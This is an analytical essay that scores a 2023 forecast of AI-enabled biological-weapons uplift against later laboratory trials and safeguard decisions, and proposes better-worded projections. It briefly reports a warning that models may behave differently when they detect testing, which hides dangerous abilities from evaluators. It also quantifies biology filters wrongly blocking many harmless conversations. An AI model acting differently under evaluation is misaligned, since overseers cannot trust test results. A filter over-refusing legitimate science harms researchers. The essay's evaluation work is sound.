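The condition about safeguards also matters because developers have tried hard to stop novices from gaining dangerous abilities from public chatbots. The absence of visible gains therefore doesn't refute the claim. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company launched that model with almost all biology queries blocked. A company that sells to scientists loses business by doing this, so its concern is probably sincere, though it could still be mistaken.

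### The case that it failed

No published test has shown a model supplying what Amodei called "all the missing pieces". In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial in which five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a catastrophic scenario. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and a skilled user of AI. Scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan, and the teams said the model helped least with acquiring and producing what the plan required. A model that leaves critical gaps in these teams' plans hasn't supplied all the missing pieces for someone with much less training.

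He also predicted that a wider range of people would become capable of causing biological harm. But Anthropic's firmest statement about uplift concerns well-resourced groups, many of which could have hired experts. The only large laboratory trial with novices found no significant benefit from using AI. Its participants used models without the classifiers that block dangerous requests, so his condition about safeguards doesn't account for the result.

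That trial ran in the summer of 2025, at the start of the two-to-three-year period. It is good evidence that the projection had not come true within two years, at least for a large effect on novices. It is much weaker evidence about three years, because models improved considerably after the trial and nobody has published a comparable trial of the newer ones.

By September 2025, six weeks into the window, Anthropic was also describing the risk in milder terms than the "grave threat" of the hearing. It placed discussions of AI and biorisk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and disclosed that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk. "Low-probability" probably refers to the chance of an attack, not to what models can do, so it isn't a retraction of the projection.

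Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 is weaker evidence against Amodei's projection than it may seem. Anthropic judged that the model gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop biological weapons. But Sonnet 5 is less capable than the company's best models, and Amodei was talking about what the most advanced systems would be able to do.

### Scoring the different readings

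Both cases use the same facts, and they disagree about what the sentence meant. The table scores five readings, from weakest to strongest.

| Reading of the 2023 claim | Position when the window closed |
|---|---|
| Developers cannot exclude that models significantly help people with basic training | True, and slightly early (May 2025) |
| A developer judges that its model gives such help | Close: Anthropic treated models as CB-1 in June and July 2026, and stated the judgement plainly in September |
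| Novices with a model succeed in the laboratory much more often than novices without one | Not shown for mid-2025 models; untested for 2026 models |
| A model fills in every missing step of a plan | Not shown; critical gaps remained in every plan in the June 2026 trial |
| Many more people can carry out a large-scale attack | Nobody has measured this |

The projection was a good warning of when developers would lose confidence that their models were safe. Judging by the public evidence, what it projected models could do for an ordinary person has not come true, though there is little evidence from the last twelve months of the projection period.

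The 2023 projection had some content, but it was so vague that there is a good case for not scoring it at all. If "substantial" meant 30%, the most likely outcome was that models would not reach the ability, and either result would have been compatible with the claim. Still, the claim would have looked plainly wrong if progress had stalled in 2024 and developers had still been able to rule out meaningful help in July 2026.

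Judging the projection by developers' decisions creates another problem, because Anthropic made the projection, designed most of the tests, wrote the thresholds and decided whether its models had crossed them. It has also reworded the thresholds. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the April 2026 Mythos Preview card, a model then reached CB-2 if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By June, the model had to substitute for scarce experts. Mythos 5 might have met the "significantly help" part of the earlier wording, since Anthropic thought it could significantly uplift well-resourced groups. The new definition may well be better, but a forecaster can't judge whether a projected date was right if the definition of the threshold keeps changing.

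### A more specific timeline from 2025

An independent analyst published a more detailed timeline in the second half of 2025, after the release of GPT-5. It gave a median date for each ability, meaning the analyst thought the ability was as likely to arrive before that date as after it.

| Ability of AI systems | Median date | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Help experts acquire and use known biological weapons | Already reached | OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that o3 could help experts with planning |
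| Help novices do the same | Late 2025 | Anthropic judged in September 2026 that a model could; no laboratory demonstration |
| Help experts develop novel weapons | Late 2026 | Anthropic saw significant uplift for well-resourced groups but judged CB-2 not crossed |
| Help novices develop novel weapons | Early 2028 | Too early to score |

This forecast is easier to check than Amodei's claim, because it separates novices from experts and known weapons from novel ones. Even so, when late 2025 arrived, it was hard to tell whether the prediction about novices had come true. Developers had been unable to rule out the ability since the spring, but Anthropic did not affirm it until the following September, and no laboratory trial had demonstrated it. The analyst was also forecasting only a few months ahead, which is much easier than forecasting two or three years ahead.

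The analyst derived the date for novel weapons from METR's time horizon. GPT-5 could complete about half of software tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes. If that length doubled every four months, it would pass eight hours around April 2026. The horizon for 80% success had usually been about a quarter as long, so it would pass eight hours two doublings later, in December 2026. The analyst then assumed that a model which reliably completes eight-hour tasks could help experts with novel biological research. No data supported this assumption, and the analyst admitted that measures like the time horizon are "at best very weak proxies" for biological ability.

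For novices, the analyst proposed a more concrete set of signs, including that models could help 10% of non-experts make influenza virus. Even this sign is open to interpretation. In the Active Site trial, 12% of the internet-only group completed the virus-production task with a harmless virus. If the sign only requires that 10% of people succeed, novices might meet it on a similar task without any AI.

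### Wording that would have settled it

A scorable version of the 2023 projection might have read: "By 25 July 2026, a randomised trial will show that at least 30% of people with some university science but almost no laboratory experience can complete a harmless task that stands in for making a virus within eight weeks, using the best available model without safeguards. Their success rate will be at least three times that of people with only the internet. The probability of this result is 40%."

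This criterion specifies the people, the task, the time allowed, the comparison, the size of the effect and the chance of being wrong. An easy task doesn't count as uplift because the gain must be threefold, and a rise from 1% to 3% doesn't count as a large new danger because the success rate must reach 30%.

In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence with models and 6.6% without, which is far from these figures. The statement would therefore have been false for mid-2025 models. It would also have resolved as false for the models of July 2026, but only because nobody had published a trial of them. A careful forecaster would add that the question is void unless a trial uses a model less than six months old. Under that condition the question would currently be void, because nobody knows whether the statement is true of the latest models.

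Wording a projection exactly is therefore of little use unless somebody commits to making the measurement that would test it. At the same hearing, Amodei asked Congress to fund research on measuring AI systems and suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology oversee it. If Congress had funded one standard laboratory trial a year from 2024, it would have had three results by the end of the projection period.

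A stated probability also lets readers score a forecaster by degree. The Brier score, a common method, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If the event didn't happen, a forecaster who had said 20% would score 0.04 and one who had said 80% would score 0.64. But a single result is limited evidence of who forecasts better, because the first forecaster gave the actual outcome only four times the probability that the second did (80% against 20%). Separate forecasts for success rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, in each of several years, would provide much more evidence about whose projections to trust, although less than the same number of independent forecasts, because the outcomes would be related.

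## How much evidence each decision needs

Amodei's 2023 warning was too vague to score well as a forecast, but senators did not need an exact forecast to decide whether to fund better measurement. Beliefs about when models will become dangerous should depend only on the evidence, while decisions about what to do in the meantime also depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

Consider a developer deciding whether to add a safeguard to a new model. If the model is harmless, the safeguard costs an amount F for nothing. If the model is dangerous and has no safeguard, the loss is M. With a probability p that the model is dangerous, the expected cost of a needless safeguard is F × (1 − p), and the expected cost of leaving it out is M × p. Adding the safeguard is the cheaper choice whenever

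p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is 19 times F, the threshold is 5%. So a developer that leaves out a safeguard only when it is 95% sure a model lacks an ability is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula assumes that the safeguard would prevent the whole loss. If it prevented only half, the threshold would be about 10%.

High stakes justify acting at a lower probability of danger, but they don't make the danger more likely. A 5% chance of a dangerous model next year may be a strong reason to prepare for one, but it doesn't justify announcing that one is coming.

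### The case against strong claims

In December 2024, Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere and his colleagues published *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the best-known argument that the evidence was too weak. They concluded that threat models, meaning accounts of how AI would lead to biological harm, were often speculative and that the tests of them were immature.

Four studies examined whether chatbots help people plan an attack. In the earliest, Soice and colleagues gave small groups of students access to chatbots and concluded that the technology would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But the study had no internet-only group, so it could not show what the chatbots had added. The RAND and OpenAI studies included that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or full statistics.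 The contractor Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies.

Peppin and colleagues also argued that information is only an early part of what an attacker needs. They knew of no experiment linking better information from a chatbot to success at the later stages. They judged that specialised biological tools still failed in unexpected ways and would improve unevenly, because biological training data is expensive and often proprietary. They concluded that biological harm from AI was a future risk and not an immediate threat, but that dismissing it "would be irresponsible".

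Their criticism of the early studies was fair, but it also weakens their own claim that the available evidence suggested chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk. That claim rested largely on studies too small to rule out a real increase.

Later trials have met some of their demands.

| What the paper asked for | Position by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with the internet alone | The Active Site and Los Alamos trials both had one |
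| Realistic, hands-on work | Both trials put novices in a laboratory |
| Larger samples and published methods | Active Site registered its plan and recruited 153 people, but few succeeded |
| Analysis of the whole chain from intention to release | No trial covers it |
| Evidence on specialised biological tools | The large novice trial tested only general chatbots |

Romero-Severson and colleagues defined real uplift as raising a beginner's practical skill enough that they can do a complex technical task competently, which is much closer to what the paper called for than a score for a written plan. There has been less progress on biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, published a brief on them in July 2026, *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, and its subtitle still describes the risks as "preliminary".

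The newer evidence is also only partly independent of AI developers. The Frontier Model Forum funded the Active Site trial together with Sentinel Bio, and each had a representative on its advisory board. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Blinded scoring and a registered outcome left the funders little room to influence the result, so this is a much smaller concern than it would be if a developer had run and graded the trial itself.

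The trial's null result supports Peppin and colleagues' scepticism about the chatbots of their time. It is weaker support for scepticism about later chatbots, because Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back.

### Waiting for proof

The main reply to demands for stronger evidence is that proof may arrive too late to be useful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

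More than 100 experts contributed to that report, which makes no specific policy recommendations. It came out in February 2026 but covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it could not include the Active Site result, which also appeared in February. Policymakers who rely on careful reviews have to wait for the review as well as the research.

Bengio and colleagues also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability before release. A reassuring result is weaker evidence if the model may have behaved differently because it was being tested. This concern applies mostly to a developer's automated tests and probably less to eight weeks of ordinary questions from novices.

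Anthropic gave two reasons for acting on biological risk before the evidence was conclusive. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so missing a danger could lead to unusually large losses. Cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and widely available equipment may also have weakened the material barriers that once stopped most people, which would make better advice more likely to lead to harm. Anthropic did not estimate how much more likely.

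Peppin and colleagues end their paper with Carl Sagan's rule that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. That is a good rule for claims, but people can build a safeguard without claiming that the danger is present, so ordinary evidence can be enough to justify building one.

Taken too far, the argument against waiting for proof would justify any precaution, because nobody can reduce the probability of danger to zero. The argument is strongest when evidence and safeguards both take a long time to produce. If researchers could detect a dangerous ability within a week and developers could block it the next day, waiting for proof would add very little risk.

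### A trial every six months

Righetti proposed ways to shorten that delay in a February 2026 post for METR. Developers typically have between a few days and a few weeks from the end of training to release, which is too short for an eight-week laboratory trial. He would keep testing every model on benchmarks and add in-depth randomised trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmark results are still informative about laboratory work. Active Site calls its own result a "snapshot" and asks for continuing measurement.

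The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, so a laboratory trial is not unusually expensive for the field. At that price, two trials a year would cost about $3.8 million.

Righetti considers skilled staff, especially people who can run the operation, harder to find than money. If later trials took over a year each, as the first did, starting one every six months would require at least three teams working at once. He expects later trials to go faster because the first team has already solved many practical problems.

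More frequent trials would not by themselves solve the problem of small samples. Four trials like the first would together have about 300 people per group, close to the 340 needed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. But the first and fourth would start 18 months apart and test different models, so combining all four would give an average across models of different ages.

Righetti also recommends registering predictions before each trial. Predictions recorded in advance show whether the result was surprising and make it harder for people to claim later that they had expected it. Parry and colleagues collected such forecasts before the Active Site result. Righetti says that a future result, such as an uplift of 15 percentage points, would be easier to judge for importance now that a baseline exists.

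A developer could also state in advance what it would do after each result. It might promise to keep its strictest safeguards if the gain exceeded 15 points, and to consider relaxing them if the whole confidence interval lay below 5 points. Without such a promise, the developer can dismiss a small gain as noise or treat a null result as proof of safety.

His third proposal is to build safeguards before any trial shows that they are needed. Recent filters for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers several months to build. Using a filter early also exposes its faults and lets developers reduce how many legitimate scientific questions it blocks.

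#### The delay between a new ability and a result

The Active Site trial began on 26 June 2025, ended on 22 August and was published on 18 February 2026, almost eight months after it began. Suppose a new trial started every six months and each took eight months from start to publication. A dangerous model released just after one trial began would have to wait six months for the next, so nobody would learn of the danger from a trial for about 14 months. For a model released at a random point in the cycle, the average delay would be about 11 months.

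Adding new models to a trial already under way would help only a little. Active Site added GPT-5 during its trial, but participants had it for only about the last two weeks.

The next table assumes a six-month trial cycle and, in the first row, that a safeguard takes six months to build.

| Developer's policy | Longest time a dangerous model is available without the safeguard |
|---|---|
| Start building when the trial reports | 20 months |
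| Build in advance and switch on when the trial reports | 14 months |
| The same, but the trial reports one month after it ends | 9 months |
| Switch on at release unless the danger can be ruled out | None |

Building in advance saves six months, and faster reporting saves another five. Both are worth doing, but neither protects people as soon as a model is released. Righetti also mentions a continuous trial, in which researchers recruit new participants as new models appear. That could remove the wait for the next trial to start, but recruiting enough people for each model would still take time.

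These figures also depend on the first trial detecting the danger. If a model triples the odds of success, a trial of Active Site's size would miss the effect about 27% of the time, and a miss would delay the correct result by at least six months. For someone who expects dangerous models within two years, even the 14-month delay is more than half the time available.

### Five decisions

The delay matters much more for some decisions than for others, because some mistakes are easy to correct.

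| Decision | Evidence it needs | Cost of overestimating the danger | Cost of underestimating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start building safeguards | A plausible route to harm and improving models | Some wasted engineering work | No working safeguard when one is needed |
| Switch them on for a release | Failure to rule out serious help | Blocked research and lost customers | Exposure until the developer corrects it |
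| Release model weights | Good evidence that serious help is unlikely, even without safeguards | Delayed benefits for researchers and businesses | Exposure that nobody can reverse |
| Pass a law | Evidence that the rule would reduce the risk | Costly rules that are hard to repeal | Years without protection |
| State a date publicly | Evidence for every step of the projection | A false alarm that discredits later warnings | False reassurance |

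Starting to build safeguards requires little evidence. If the work costs $10 million and being caught without a safeguard would cost $1 billion, the formula gives a threshold of about 1%. The 2024 evidence was probably enough, even on Peppin and colleagues' reading, because they expected a future risk. They could still object to building the wrong safeguard, since a filter designed for beginners' questions to a chatbot would do little about a specialised biological tool.

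Switching on a safeguard is more disruptive because it affects every user. Anthropic's filters check users' messages and the model's answers in real time, and block a narrow class of information. Even an accurate filter can block many harmless conversations for each malicious one. If 1 in 10,000 biology conversations is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, then among a million conversations it blocks 95 malicious ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A developer therefore needs to know how often its filter is wrong, as well as how dangerous the model might be.

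Still, "cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for switching safeguards on, because the developer can relax them later. Righetti points out that a company that keeps control of a model can also tighten safeguards if a later trial finds a problem, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. But a company might never be able to rule the danger out, so it should say which result would lead it to relax the safeguards. Otherwise, they could become permanent without proof that they are needed.

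Releasing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, lets anyone with suitable computers run a copy. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall the weights afterwards, users can remove safeguards more easily, and developers can't monitor how people use the model. Righetti says that testing every six months is not enough for irreversible releases.

If a model added 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of a serious outbreak and its developer corrected the problem after 14 months, the total added risk would be about 0.12 percentage points. If the weights remained available and equally dangerous for ten years, the total would be about 1 percentage point, more than eight times as much. Better defences could reduce the later risk, but better tools built around the model could increase it. Righetti notes that other people may take months to develop those tools.

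Evidence for releasing weights therefore has to cover future users and tools as well as today's average novice, and no single trial could do this. Even if none of 77 novices succeeded with a model, a true success rate of almost 4% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Tests with trained scientists, skilled AI users, and versions of the model adapted for biology would add useful evidence.

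Withholding weights also has downsides, particularly for researchers and companies with little money, who benefit most from open models. But a developer that waits can still release the weights next year. The case for waiting is weaker if an equally capable model is already public, because releasing another then adds less risk.

How much evidence a law needs depends on what the law requires. A duty to test models and report the results needs little evidence about the size of uplift, since its purpose is to produce that evidence. A ban on models above a certain threshold needs evidence that the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. The 2023 White House executive order set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Peppin and colleagues questioned whether these thresholds identify dangerous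 models, because small models sometimes match larger ones, developers can change the share of biological data to avoid the lower threshold, and biological tools need less computation.

Lawmakers can limit the downsides of acting early by setting a review date or letting a regulator update the thresholds. Hong and colleagues similarly argue that policy should adapt to continuing laboratory tests rather than rest on a judgement about current models. Some measures depend less on the uplift estimate. For example, screening orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous purchase whether or not the buyer used AI.

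Publicly stating a date needs the most evidence. It is a claim about the world, so the harm of being unprepared can't make up for gaps in the evidence. An adviser who thinks an ability has a 5% chance of arriving by 2028 may be right to ask for money now. But if the adviser gets the money by saying the ability will arrive by 2028, and it doesn't, officials may ignore the next warning even if it has better support. A date that is too late can do as much damage by encouraging officials to postpone their preparations. A developer can avoid both problems by explaining that it can't rule out the ability and is adding safeguards for that reason.

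### A checklist for a projection

A projection with a date attached should pass seven checks.

1. It names an outcome, a group of people and a date.
2. It uses at least three comparable measurements. With trials every six months, researchers would publish the third about 20 months after starting the first.
3. Its conclusion survives a change of curve. If a straight line and constant growth in odds give very different answers, the forecaster should report both.
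4. Somebody has tested the transfer from what researchers measured to what the projection is about. A projection from benchmark scores needs evidence that earlier gains in those scores came with gains in the laboratory.
5. No fixed bottleneck would stop the growth before the projected level.
6. It gives a probability.
7. It says what result would count against it.

Here is a weak projection: "AI's biology skills are growing exponentially, so within two or three years amateurs will be able to make bioweapons."

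A strong forecast requires data that nobody has yet, so the example below is invented. In this example, researchers run the same laboratory trial in June 2026, 2027 and 2028, each time with 300 novices using the best available models. The success rates with the models are 10%, 17% and 28%, while the internet-only group stays near 7%. A forecaster then writes: "There is a 70% probability that between 35% and 50% of science students without laboratory experience will complete this trial's harmless virus tasks with the best available model in June 2029. A result below 28% would count against continued growth."

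| Check | Weak projection | Strong projection |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, group and date | "Amateurs" and "make bioweapons" are undefined, and the date covers a whole year | States all three |
| Comparable measurements | Gives none | Has three, from the same trial design |
| Another curve | Assumes exponential growth | A straight line gives 36%, constant growth in odds 42% and an exponential 47%, all within the range |
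| Transfer | Assumes that biology skills on tests become practical ability | Projects the same laboratory work that the trials measured |
| Bottleneck | Ignores materials and manual skill | Passes if records show that every step already succeeds more than half the time |
| Probability | "Will" implies certainty | 70% |
| Result against it | Names none | Below 28% |

The forecaster gives the strong projection a 30% chance of being wrong. A result of 33% would mildly disappoint the forecaster, while 20% would be good evidence that growth had stopped. If the forecaster replaced "complete this trial's harmless virus tasks" with "make a biological weapon", the projection would fail the transfer check, because none of the three trials measured the additional steps a weapon would require.
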